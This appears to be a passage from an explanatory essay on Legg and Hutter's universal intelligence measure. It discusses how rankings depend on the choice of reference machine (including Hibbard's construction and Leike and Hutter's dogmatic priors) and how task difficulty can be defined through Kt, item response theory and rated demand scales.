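In Legg and Hutter's defence, every other way of weighting infinitely many environments has the same problem. An environment with a low K also isn't necessarily easy, because a short program can behave in complicated ways. Hutter gives the example of fractals, endlessly detailed pictures that come from repeating a one-line formula. But tasks that matter to people and need long descriptions, such as running a hospital under one country's laws, would still have almost no weight.

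Alexander instead compares two agents by an election, with the environments as voters. Each environment counts as a vote for whichever agent earns more reward in it, however small the margin. With infinitely many voters there is no ordinary majority, so Alexander uses an ultrafilter, a mathematical rule that specifies which sets of voters are large enough to win.

Ranking agents with an ultrafilter is the opposite extreme from simplicity weighting. Each environment has one vote, but unless a single environment decides every election, no finite group of environments can affect the result, so even all the environments of up to 100 bits together have no effect. Ultrafilters with no such deciding environment exist, but mathematicians have proved that nobody can write one down explicitly. Two of them may rank the same agents differently, so someone would still have to choose between them.

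### Questions and answers

Hibbard objects more directly to the use of Occam's razor. When scientists look for a program that explains their data, the program is an answer, and it makes sense to prefer a short one. In universal intelligence, the programs are the test questions, and longer ones are harder, so arguably they should count for more.

Legg and Hutter's argument gives a reason not to weight longer programs more heavily. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so every program on the examiner's list is also a possible explanation of what the agent observes. If longer programs had more weight, the examiner might reward agents that continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58 rather than 10. Hibbard also concedes that weights can't keep increasing with program length if there are infinitely many programs.

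Hibbard's finite version of the measure sets a smallest and a largest permitted size for environments. Because this leaves finitely many environments, the examiner may give complex ones more weight than simple ones. The lower limit also prevents a few tiny environments from deciding the score. However, the examiner now has to choose two limits and a set of weights, choices that Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid.

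The economists Dominitz and Manski reject the appeal to Occam's razor in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They welcome the idea of judging decisions across a wide range of environments. But they consider "simplicity" a vague word that people interpret very differently, and they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They point out that nature contains both the simple and the complex, since particles form molecules and planets, and people form firms and nations.

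The charge of vagueness doesn't really apply to Legg and Hutter, because K is exact for a given reference machine. The other charge is harder to answer. The number-sequence example shows that people regard the simplest continuation as the intelligent one, but it doesn't show that simple environments are common. The compression results of Goldblum and colleagues suggest that real data are simpler than random data, but they fall far short of showing that each extra bit makes an environment half as likely.

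### The cost of computing

Universal intelligence doesn't depend on how much computing an agent does, but some other definitions take this into account. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, defines intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter consider the reference to limited resources either unnecessary or wrong. They argue that if every real agent has limited resources, the definition needn't mention them, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

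They apply the same reasoning to a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. If it succeeded across a wide range of environments, they would give it a high score. They consider efficiency an important but separate goal for AI research. However, their measure does reward agents for learning from few observations, since slow learners miss rewards while they learn.

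This is a consistent position for a definition, but it gives the top score to an agent nobody can build. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which relates intelligence to the energy a system uses, starts from Legg and Hutter's formula. Because nobody can compute that formula in practice, the paper replaces it with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks. Someone then has to choose the tasks and their weights some other way.

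### A definition and not a test

Nobody can compute K, so nobody can compute an agent's universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that they have defined intelligence, and that a practical test is a separate project. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define an infinite sequence as random if it has no pattern that allows it to be compressed significantly. No one can check for every possible pattern, so people run a list of statistical tests. If passing those tests were the definition, someone could use an obvious rule to build a sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter think researchers should accept that their tests are imperfect and improve them without changing the definition.

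The comparison is a good one for benchmarks too, since a developer can train a system to pass a fixed list of tasks. But the definition is of limited help in comparing two agents. Suppose the three environments in the example were only the first three tested, out of infinitely many. Their weights add up to 0.157, so the untested environments could have a total weight of up to 0.843. The generalist leads the specialist by 0.102 so far, and results in the other environments could easily reverse that.

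Legg and Hutter still use the measure as a theoretical guide in their 2026 paper with Genewein and others. They describe a range of intelligence from human level up to AIXI, and say that their use of the score is "not literal". If all computable tasks seem too broad a population, they suggest keeping only the tasks of present or future human interest, or giving those tasks more weight. They warn that dropping the other tasks entirely would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal.

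## Choosing the reference machine

The weights in universal intelligence come from K, which depends on the choice of reference machine. This choice seems harmless because, by the invariance theorem, the complexity of any object differs by at most a constant number of bits, c, between two universal machines. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the usual practice in algorithmic information theory is to treat the choice as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

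The choice of reference machine has little effect on prediction over long sequences. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence by considering every program that could produce it and giving shorter programs more weight. If the sequence is computable, the method makes a limited number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the machine changes that limit only by a constant. If the constant is a few hundred mistakes, it hardly matters over a billion predictions.

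In a capability score, however, a task's weight is 2 to the power −K, so a difference of c bits in K can change the weight by a factor of 2^c. For ten bits, that factor is 1,024. Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, and for 300 bits the factor is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### Ten bits reverse a ranking

In the earlier example with three environments, the generalist scored about seven times as high as the specialist. Suppose someone now measures program lengths on a different machine, where the program for the third environment is only 1 bit long and the programs for the other two are 10 bits longer than before.

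| | Old weight | New weight | Specialist's result | Generalist's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 1/8 | 1/8,192 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Second environment | 1/32 | 1/32,768 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Third environment | 1/1,024 | 1/2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Score on the old machine | | | 0.017 | 0.119 |
| Score on the new machine | | | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The specialist now leads by ten to one, though neither agent has changed and no environment's complexity has moved by more than ten bits.

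Such a machine is easy to design. It runs the third environment when its program is the single digit 1. To run anything else, the programmer types ten zeros and then the program for the old machine.

Hibbard proved that the same trick works for any environment. For every computable environment μ and every margin of error ε above zero, there is a universal machine on which every agent π has a score of

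V(π, μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π, μ)/2 + ε

To prove this, take any universal machine and choose a number n large enough that 2^(−n) is less than ε. The new machine runs μ when given the program "1". When given n zeros followed by a program for the old machine, it runs that program as the old machine would. On all other inputs it runs forever without output. It can still run every program the old machine could, so it is universal.

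The shortest program for μ is now one bit long, so μ has a weight of 1/2. Every other environment needs a program of n zeros followed by its old program, so its weight is at most 2^(−n) times what it was. By Kraft's inequality, the old weights added up to at most one, so the new weights of these other environments add up to less than ε. An agent's score is therefore half its result in μ, plus less than ε from all the other environments together.

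If μ is chess, a program that plays perfect chess and can do nothing else gets almost the highest score possible. The length of the rules makes no difference, because they are part of the machine. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives a similar example, using a string that records a million coin tosses. A random program has a chance of about 2^(−1,000,000) of printing that string on an ordinary machine, but a chance of more than 1/2 on a machine that prints it when given the program "0".

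### Heaven and hell

Leike and Hutter work with an agent's prior, which is the weight it gives to each possible environment before it has seen anything. They call a prior universal if it gives every computable environment a positive weight and the weights add up to at most 1. They also discount later rewards, so that an agent's result in any environment lies between 0 and 1.

Their basic tool is a lemma about mixing. Suppose you cut all the weights in a universal prior to a thousandth of what they were and give the remaining 99.9% to one computable environment of your choice. The new prior is also universal, because every environment still has some weight, and a universal machine corresponds to it.

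Suppose the chosen environment has two actions. If the agent's first action is "left", it gets the full reward forever ("heaven"). If its first action is "right", it gets nothing forever ("hell"). Under the mixed prior, every agent that starts with "left" scores more than 0.999 and every agent that starts with "right" scores less than 0.001. An agent's later actions make no noticeable difference to its score.

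AIXI has the highest score of any agent on its own reference machine, but another machine can give it almost the lowest. To construct such a machine, someone can find AIXI's first action and give a weight of 1 − ε to an environment where that action leads to the minimum reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores at most ε, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 1 − ε.

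Mixing can also inflate an agent's score. For any computable policy, however foolish, there is an environment that gives full reward as long as the agent follows that policy and none once it deviates. Mixing in this environment gives the policy a score of at least 1 − ε, which is within ε of the best possible. Leike and Hutter prove a similar result by a different method, and observe that on some reference machine an agent that does nothing has close to the highest possible intelligence score.

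### The dogmatic prior

A designer can also leave the measure alone and build AIXI on a bad machine. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow any computable policy π the designer chooses. The prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows π, but gives no reward after the agent first departs from it.

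While AIXI follows π, this environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so AIXI cannot tell them apart and their relative weights never change. With ε = 0.01, the punishing environment keeps 100/101 of the weight, or about 99%. AIXI can then expect a reward of at most 1/101 from any departure, so it stays with π as long as it expects π to earn more than 0.01. If π earns 0.02 and some other policy would really earn 1, AIXI keeps earning 0.02 and never learns that the other policy is better.

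In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. If the policy π gets every third bit right and the rest wrong, an AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior gets an average reward of 1/3 per step, less than the 1/2 it could expect from tossing a coin. An AIXI that cares only about its next reward still predicts well, because the possible loss of later rewards doesn't affect its choices.

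A badly built AIXI of this kind can score within any chosen margin of the minimum on an ordinary machine. The lowest possible score belongs to an agent that minimises reward as thoroughly as AIXI maximises it. Because discounting makes later rewards hardly count, a computable agent can come very close to that score by memorising only that agent's first few actions. A dogmatic prior then makes AIXI follow the memorised policy.

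This also shows why the invariance theorem limits the harm a bad prior does to a predictor but not to an agent. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so a bad prior causes only a limited number of mistakes, but an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly, as Leike and Hutter point out, but this doesn't help if it never tries another policy.

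Another of their constructions gives every agent the same score. Suppose only the first m steps count and there are two actions. Each program for the new machine begins with m extra bits, which tell the machine at each step whether to swap the agent's action for the other one. Every pattern of swaps has equal weight, so whatever the agent chooses, the environment receives the equivalent of m coin tosses. This resembles a No Free Lunch theorem, except that the weights here come from program length.

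### Can a different agent escape?

Several researchers have tried to repair AIXI by making it explore. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls universal intelligence "entirely subjective", but proves that a different agent, which uses Thompson sampling, has a guarantee that doesn't depend on the prior in this way. This agent picks one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that one were real, then picks again. In the long run, its expected reward approaches the best available.

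Kim and Lee (2026) describe an agent called AIQI in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. AIQI predicts its own future rewards without modelling the environment, and it acts at random a fixed share of the time. They prove that it eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best available reward, provided its candidate predictions include the correct one. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can guarantee this in every computable environment for margins below 1/4.

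These results improve the agent but don't fix the score. They compare the agent's eventual performance with the best it could do from its current situation. An agent that enters hell while exploring meets this standard, because no agent could do better there. Universal intelligence counts rewards from the first step, so even the most thorough explorer scores almost nothing in the heaven-and-hell environment if its first action is wrong.

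### No ranking holds on every machine

Almost no conclusions about how agents compare are true for every reference machine, so the usual practice of keeping only conclusions that don't depend on the machine would rule out nearly all of them.

Hutter claims that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. This claim doesn't depend on the choice of reference machine, but Leike and Hutter prove that it is true of every agent. If two deterministic agents act differently at some point, one environment leads both to that point, then gives the first agent full reward forever and the second nothing. Another environment does the reverse, so neither agent does at least as well as the other in every environment.

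Hibbard's proposition provides a machine for each of those environments. If agent A earns more than agent B in some environment, A has the higher score on the machine that gives that environment half the weight, provided ε is less than half the difference in earnings. Another environment favours B, so B has the higher score on another machine. The choice of machine can therefore put either of two deterministic agents ahead if they ever behave differently in the same circumstances while rewards still count.

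These results hold for some reference machines, and Leike and Hutter describe the ones in their proofs as unnatural. Nobody would choose such a machine by accident, but ruling them out on principle requires a definition of what makes a machine natural.

### Small machines and short compilers

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change the ranking. Hibbard reports that they discussed limiting the machine's own complexity. One way to do this is to allow only Turing machines with few states and symbols. This would exclude a machine with a million coin tosses built into it. It would do less about the heaven-and-hell environment, which only has to check one action and might need few extra states. Many small machines would also remain, and they might produce different rankings.

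Hibbard prefers an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic. People describe the physical world mostly in numbers and use such languages for their best predictions, so short programs in them should tend to resemble the world. The suggestion is sensible, but it deliberately favours one kind of environment, and someone would still have to choose the language and its built-in functions.

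Leike and Hutter consider a rule based on compilers, where a compiler is the extra code that lets one machine run another's programs. The rule would require a proposed machine and some trusted machine to each have a short compiler for the other, which should prevent anyone from hiding a complicated environment behind a one-bit program. It would exclude the machine that swaps actions, since that machine needs m extra bits to run an ordinary program, and m could be a million.

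The rule is less effective against dogmatic machines. A dogmatic machine needs only about log₂(1/ε) bits to run ordinary programs, or 7 bits when ε is 0.01. In the other direction, the compiler has to describe the trusted machine, the policy and ε, but a policy such as "always do nothing" has a very short description. The rule therefore excludes complicated dogmas but may allow simple ones. It also requires a trusted machine, and Leike and Hutter concede that this only shifts the problem to choosing that machine.

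### Müller's random walk

Müller tried to identify natural machines without assuming at the start that any particular machine was natural. His idea was that unnatural machines are hard for other machines to imitate. For example, the machine with a million coin tosses built in can imitate an ordinary one after reading one extra bit, but the ordinary machine must read all million bits to imitate it.

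A random walk between machines can be built by feeding a universal machine one bit at a time. After each bit, the machine is waiting for the rest of its program and counts as a new machine. If both possible bits lead to universal machines, a coin toss decides between them. The walk should move easily from strange machines to ordinary ones and only rarely back. If the share of time spent at each machine settled to a fixed value in the long run, that share could serve as the machine's naturalness. Averaging complexity over all machines, weighted by these shares, would then give a measure that didn't depend on the choice of machine.

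No such shares exist. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines in which the first passes to the second with probability 1/2, the second to the third with probability 3/4, the third to the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. A walk that starts at the beginning of the chain has at least a 28.8% chance of following it forever. Because walks can escape in this way, every machine's long-run share is zero. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

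The walk does settle down for some restricted collections of machines, such as one where a certain string of bits always resets the machine to the same starting point. But if it settles down for one collection, it also does so for another in which every machine's outputs have been renamed by a computable rule, and there is no theoretical reason to prefer either collection.

Müller thinks this problem will defeat every attempt to remove the constants. For example, a physicist describing a box of gas as a string may list the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and the two strings may have different complexities. We can't limit the damage by allowing only simple renamings, such as swapping the two lists, because we would need a machine on which to measure their simplicity. Müller's theorem covers only the random walk, and the wider conclusion rests on this argument about renaming,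 but no one seems to have found a way around it.

### Later work on natural machines

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, August 2026) suggests that averaging wouldn't have helped much even if Müller had found a set of weights. Young studies predictors that average over all universal machines. For any positive weights that a program can approximate from below, the average is the prior of a single universal machine, and every universal machine's prior can be written as such an average. Averaging over machines is therefore another way of choosing one. Young calls this a partial answer to the question of natural machines, because it means a class of machines with special virtues can't allow arbitrary weights of this kind.

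Young's predictor can improve its weights as it sees more data. Its total extra loss, compared with the true source of the data, is at most log₂(1/w) bits, where w is the source's initial weight. If w was 2^(−100), the loss is at most 100 bits in total, or an average of at most a tenth of a bit per sequence over 1,000 sequences. A capability score can't correct bad initial weights in a similar way, because running an agent on more tasks provides evidence about the agent but not about how much each task should count.

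*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (September 2026) takes a more relaxed view, concluding that the specific choice of machine matters little as long as the constants are small. It proposes that everyone agree on a minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option that people settle on because it stands out. Individuals could still write programs in their favourite languages, but they would openly count the interpreters as part of what they already know. This position is reasonable for the paper's subject, which is how well learners predict. Agreeing on one machine would also stop evaluators from picking a machine to suit their favourite agent. But a constant of ten bits, which is small by the standards of the theory, was enough to reverse the ranking of the specialist and the generalist.

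### Symmetric machines

In 2019, Alexander doubted that anyone would prove interesting structural properties of universal intelligence, because such properties would either depend on arbitrary choices or be too general to be informative. Alexander and Hutter (2021) proved one in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* by restricting the choice of reference machine.

If rewards can range from −1 to 1, environments can punish as well as reward, and each has a mirror image that is identical except that every reward has the opposite sign. A reference machine is symmetric if every environment has the same complexity as its mirror image on that machine. With a suitable encoding of environments, you can make a universal machine symmetric by adding one bit to the start of each program to specify whether to reverse the rewards.

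On a symmetric machine, any agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly zero. If it earns 0.7 in some environment by luck, it earns −0.7 in the mirror image, and the two have equal weight. An agent that does nothing scores zero, and so does Deep Blue, which would keep winning at chess even if every win earned it a negative reward. Alexander and colleagues later gave some support for requiring symmetry by proving that a seemingly weaker version of it implies the full one.

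Symmetry fixes the zero point of the scale but leaves most of the weights undetermined. If we add the extra bit to Hibbard's machine, the favoured environment and its mirror image normally have a weight of 1/4 each, and all other environments together still have less than ε. An agent that played only chess, but noticed whether winning or losing was rewarded, could outscore every generalist that played chess less well. Alexander and Hutter themselves describe a symmetric machine on which one environment and its mirror image dominate the score.

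### The machine as a dial

Alexander and Hutter also suggest that dependence on the machine could be useful, since there may be many kinds of intelligence. An evaluator interested in chess, for example, could choose a machine on which chess environments have short programs.

This is probably the most realistic way to use the formula, though it gives up on a measure independent of the evaluator's interests. Choosing a machine becomes much like giving coding 70% of the weight, and the evaluator has to defend the choice in the same way. The choice of machine is also harder for others to check than an explicit weight. Nobody can compute K, so even the person who chose the machine can't say exactly how much each environment counts.

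Leike and Hutter's mixing lemma lets an evaluator set the weights more directly. For example, the evaluator can divide 70% of the weight among a named group of environments in stated proportions, and spread the other 30% over all computable environments, with simpler ones getting more. The result is still a universal prior, and others can see and dispute the part that reflects the evaluator's interests.

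## Defining how difficult a task is

Universal intelligence weights a task by the length of its description, which is a poor guide to how hard the task is. Legg and Hutter themselves describe an environment in which the agent's observations depend on its actions in such intricate ways that only a long program can describe it. The reward is always as high as possible, so even an agent that does nothing gets a perfect result.

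They conclude that a problem is difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. They still weight environments by complexity, because an agent looking for the simplest explanation has to explain the whole environment, including the parts that don't affect the reward. But the full-reward environment adds the same amount to every agent's score, so it doesn't help distinguish between agents.

Tasks with short descriptions can also be hard, as chess is. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) proves that the shortest perfect policy for a deterministic environment is never much longer than the environment's own description. This is because a program can contain a copy of the environment, try every possible sequence of actions on it and pick the best. For chess against a fixed opponent, such a program would be short but would take far too long to run, so a useful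 definition of difficulty has to include running time as well as program length.

### Levin's Kt

The computer scientist Leonid Levin combined length and time in a measure called Kt. It adds the length of a program to the logarithm of the number of steps it takes, and finds the lowest total among all programs that do the job:

Kt(x) = min { length of p + log₂(steps taken by p) : U(p) = x }

Suppose two programs print the same string. One is 20 bits long and takes 2³⁰ steps (about a billion), so its score is 20 + 30 = 50. The other is 35 bits long and takes 2¹⁰ steps (about a thousand), so its score is 35 + 10 = 45. If no other program has a lower score, the string's Kt is 45. Kolmogorov complexity ignores time, so by that measure the 20-bit program would have the lower score.

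Because of the logarithm, one extra bit of program length adds as much to the difficulty as doubling the running time. The reason for this weighting is Levin search, a procedure for finding a program whose length and running time are not known in advance. In phase i, the search runs every program of up to i bits, allowing 2^(i−ℓ) steps for a program of length ℓ, including the time to check its output. By Kraft's inequality, phase i takes at most 2^i steps, so the first k phases take fewer than 2^(k+1).

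In the example, the 35-bit program gets the 2¹⁰ steps it needs in phase 45, and the search succeeds (ignoring the time for checking). The 20-bit program gets only 2²⁵ steps in that phase, 1/32 of the number it needs. The whole search takes fewer than 2⁴⁶ steps, or under 20 hours at a billion steps per second. If only the 20-bit program worked, the search would have to continue to phase 50, which could take 26 days. Kt is roughly the logarithm of the work needed to find a solution from scratch.

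Counting time also makes Kt computable. Suppose an 18-bit program is still running after 2³⁰ steps. We could never rule it out when computing K, but its Kt cost has already reached 48, so it can't bring Kt below 45 and we can stop it. Only finitely many programs are short enough to lower Kt, and we need to run each one for only a limited number of steps.

However, the calculation soon becomes impractical because each extra unit of Kt doubles the search time. At a Kt of 100, a machine performing a billion billion steps per second could need about 80,000 years.

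### From puzzles to tasks

Hernández-Orallo used Kt to set the difficulty of the C-test, a set of letter-sequence puzzles that people tended to find harder as Kt rose. Hernández-Orallo later pointed out that the task and the solution are the same in these puzzles, because the program that generates the sequence is also the pattern the solver has to find. They differ for mazes, where the task is a program that draws mazes and a solution might be the rule "keep your right hand on the wall", which is equally short however elaborate the drawing program is.

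Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, therefore measures the cost of the solution. A policy is acceptable if its average score is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerance. The difficulty of a task μ is the cost of its cheapest acceptable policy:

Kt(μ) = min { length of π + log₂ S(π, μ) : E[R(π, μ)] ≥ 1 − ε }

S is the average number of steps that policy π takes per attempt, not counting time spent waiting. The full-reward environment is now as easy as a task can be, since doing nothing is an acceptable policy. An environment that never gives reward has infinite difficulty.

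This definition lets the designer weight tasks differently, by first deciding how much each level of difficulty counts and then dividing that weight among the tasks at that level. Hernández-Orallo shows that if difficulty is the length of the shortest acceptable policy, every level can count equally. Any task for which an 80-bit policy is acceptable has a difficulty of at most 80, so the policy's total score is finite. With Kt, the total may not be finite, because a short policy may solve a task of very high difficulty by running for an enormous time. The designer then needs a time limit, a maximum difficulty or weights that shrink as difficulty rises.

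### How good is good enough?

The tolerance can greatly affect a task's difficulty. In one of Hernández-Orallo's illustrations, the best policy for an environment has a complexity of 30, but policies with a complexity of 14 do almost as well. The difficulty is therefore 30 if we require the best score, but 14 if we accept a slightly lower one.

A fuller example is a test that psychologists have given to dolphins, sea lions and many other animals. The animal sees two panels of dots and has to choose the one with fewer. Hernández-Orallo wrote a computer version with 1 to 16 dots of varying sizes on each panel, so that the darker panel doesn't always have more dots. A program can get every case right by counting. Hernández-Orallo also tried a policy that, instead of counting, picks random points on each panel, checks how many land on black, and chooses the panel that seems lighter.

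| Pass mark | Cheapest of these policies that reaches it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Always choose left | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | Check 1 random point per panel | 0.575 |
| 0.70 | Check 10 points | 0.746 |
| 0.80 | Check 50 points | 0.8495 |
| 0.85 | Check 100 points | 0.8675 |
| 1.00 | Count the dots | 1.00 |

Increasing the number of points from one to 100 makes the policy about 100 times slower, which adds 6.6 to its cost. Many animal studies treat 80% correct as success. At that pass mark, a policy that can't count would pass a test that someone might take as evidence of counting.

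When results depend partly on luck, a searcher also has to repeat each policy to find out whether it really passes. Hernández-Orallo estimates the number of trials needed for 95% confidence as

1.96² × variance of the results / (average score − pass mark)²

With a pass mark of 0.80, this formula gives 201 trials for the 50-point policy and only 97 for the 100-point policy, because the 100-point policy's average is further above the mark. The 50-point policy therefore checks a total of 10,050 points per panel and the 100-point policy 9,700, so confirming the slower policy takes slightly less checking. Hernández-Orallo's final definition of difficulty adds the logarithm of the number of trials to the effort.

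Difficulty also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. If the task is to recite a fixed long text, and the agent sees the correct text after each attempt, a policy with only one attempt has to contain the text in some compressed form, while a policy with many can copy what it saw last time. If the number of attempts is unlimited, "try every program and keep the best" becomes an acceptable policy for many tasks, because the early failures hardly affect its average. Hernández-Orallo avoids this by fixing a finite number of attempts, or by letting the search stop once it has confirmed a policy.

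All of these definitions base difficulty on the least demanding acceptable policy, regardless of how many others are also acceptable. Hernández-Orallo considers a variant in which having several solutions makes a task less difficult. A task with one acceptable policy of 30 bits still has a difficulty of 30, but if 1,024 different 30-bit policies are acceptable, its difficulty falls to 25. This makes sense if difficulty is meant to reflect the work of searching, since a searcher would probably find one of them sooner.

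### One instance and a whole task

Most people would call 1252/626 a harder division than 6/3. Under the definition so far it is no harder, because the answer to both is 2, and the policy "print 2" would solve either division if that division were the whole task. Hernández-Orallo concludes that a single instance has a difficulty only in relation to a larger task.

To define the difficulty of an instance, we list the policy that needs the fewest resources to reach each possible pass mark on the larger task. The instance's difficulty is the amount of resources needed by the least demanding policy on that list that also solves the instance. Suppose, with invented figures, that the list for division has three policies. One needs 15 units and recognises only that a number divided by itself is 1, one needs 30 and can also divide single digits, and one needs 45 and can divide anything. Then 13528/13528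 has a difficulty of 15, 6/3 has 30 and 1252/626 has 45. The policy "Print 2" solves the last two instances, but it isn't on the list because it does too badly on division as a whole.

An instance is therefore difficult when general policies that need few resources don't solve it, which Hernández-Orallo describes as a kind of rareness. So the same question can have a different difficulty in a different collection. If a designer adds thousands of divisions with the answer 2, "print 2" may become one of those policies, and 1252/626 becomes easy. Because instance difficulty depends partly on the choice of tasks, using it to justify that choice would be partly circular.

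### The reference machine again

Program length still depends on the reference machine. If the 20-bit program in the first example took only 10 bits on another machine, its length plus the logarithm of its running time would fall to 40, and that would become the task's difficulty. Machines also differ in how many steps they need for the same job. On a machine that plays perfect chess when given the program "1", the difficulty of chess is just 1 plus the logarithm of the running time.

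For ordinary machines, though, the problem is smaller than it was for universal intelligence. A difference of ten bits was enough to reverse a ranking there, but here it would only change a difficulty of 45 to 35 or 55.

Tasks still need weights within each level of difficulty. Infinitely many tasks can share the same least demanding policy, since anyone can add irrelevant detail to a maze without changing how to solve it. They can't all count equally, so Hernández-Orallo gives the simpler ones more weight, again using the reference machine. Sorting tasks by difficulty first stops the easy tasks from dominating the score, but the choice of machine still affects which mazes count most. For single instances, the choice of machine may also determine which method the definition uses, since two division methods may be equally short and fast overall while one handles a particular division much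 more quickly.

### Difficulty from who fails

Psychologists usually estimate difficulty without any theory of what makes a question hard. They give the question to many people and see who gets it wrong. In item response theory, a common formula for the chance that a person with ability θ answers correctly is

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty, c is the chance of guessing correctly and a reflects how sharply the item separates strong solvers from weak ones. Hernández-Orallo gives an example with a = 1.5, b = 3 and c = 0.1. By the formula, someone with an ability of 1 has a 14% chance of success, someone with an ability of 3 has a 55% chance, and someone with an ability of 5 has a 96% chance.

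The method needs results from many solvers, preferably with a wide range of abilities. Hernández-Orallo points out that it is also somewhat circular, because we estimate the items' difficulties from people's abilities and people's abilities from the items. Psychologists started from informal judgements and refined both estimates over many rounds of testing.

This works reasonably well for people because people don't change much from one decade to the next. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object that the population of AI models changes every few months, and that adding new models can change the results for the old ones. Statisticians can link old and new scales through items that both groups have taken, but they must assume that the same things make an item hard for both groups.

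### Difficulty from rated demands

Zhou and colleagues instead rate what each item requires. They wrote 18 scales, covering abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, several areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual the item is. Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", with a description and three examples for every level. They then used the language model GPT-4o to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. For example, a puzzle about where a character will look for a marble that someone has moved might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

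A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items that no other scale rates higher. For knowledge of natural science, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 and answered 62% of the relevant items correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the level-5 items 500 times would lower the model's accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

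If this works, the mix of easy and hard items no longer affects a score. The choice of items within each level still does, since two items with the same rating may not be equally hard. Even so, the ratings were better than the alternatives the researchers tried at predicting which items a model would get right, especially on benchmarks the predictor hadn't seen. *Scales++* (2025) uses the same kind of ratings to choose small subsets of benchmarks that are cheaper to run.

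The levels are supposed to mean the same thing on every scale. Roughly, an item is at level 3 if it takes a random group of 10³ people to be 95% sure that at least one will answer correctly, which means that about three people in a thousand can answer it. But Zhou and colleagues used this as a rule of thumb when writing the scales and didn't test it on the world's population.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tried to check the levels against human results in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026). They define an item's level as −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly. With a base B of 10, an item that 1% of people can answer is at level 2. They took results from school and reasoning tests, and asked language models to estimate how the rest of the world would have done.

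The increase in difficulty from one level to the next varied widely between scales. On the volume scale, which reflects how long a competent person would need, each extra level cut the estimated share of people who succeed by a factor of about 32. The factor was about 5 for knowledge and about 1 for comprehension, where a higher rating made almost no difference. Averaging levels across the scales would therefore mix very different units.

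The estimates behind these factors are also uncertain. To test them, Romero and colleagues gave the models one group's results and asked them to estimate the whole sample's. The models were off by an average of three or four percentage points on a public set of reasoning puzzles, but by 12 to 16 on an international test of school mathematics and science. On that test, their estimates had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, while the group's own results had a correlation of about 0.83.

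### Tasks that nobody can solve

All of these methods have trouble with tasks that no person or current model can solve, which matter most for measuring future systems. In item response theory, if everyone fails an item, a higher difficulty always fits the results at least as well as a lower one, so the estimate has no upper limit. A problem that the next model will solve and one that will take fifty years to solve both show only failed attempts. Romero and colleagues' formula fails too, because the logarithm of p is undefined when p is zero.

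GPT-4o can rate an unsolved problem as readily as any other, because the ratings don't depend on anyone succeeding at the task. But a rating of "5+" covers everything from level 5 upwards, including impossible tasks. The rater also has to know what a solution would involve. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes the demands as what "a fully competent solver" must satisfy, and for an open problem nobody may know what that is. Five of the study's co-authors checked GPT-4o's ratings and reported gaps in their own knowledge on some of the hardest items, so their agreement with GPT-4o is weaker evidence where the ratings are most needed.

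If Levin search completes phase 45 without finding an acceptable policy, the task's difficulty is above 45. But we have no upper limit on the difficulty until someone finds an acceptable policy, so if the search keeps failing, we can't tell whether the task is very hard or impossible.

To avoid this problem, Hernández-Orallo suggests choosing a policy first and then generating tasks that it solves. The resources this policy needs set an upper limit on the tasks' difficulty, even if no person or model has ever attempted them. To establish that the tasks are that hard, the designer must still show that no policy needing fewer resources can solve them.

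## Building a test from generated programs

Hernández-Orallo's idea of generating tasks from a solution is older than language models. In 1998 he and Neus Minaya-Collado built the C-test ("C" for comprehension). They used short programs to print sequences of letters and asked people to work out which letter came next.

### The C-test

The programs ran on a very simple imaginary computer. It had three registers, each holding one letter, and an alphabet that started again at "a" after "z". To grade a sequence, the designers searched through possible programs for the one with the lowest Kt, and used that Kt as the sequence's difficulty. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, gives three of the items:

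| Difficulty | Sequence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

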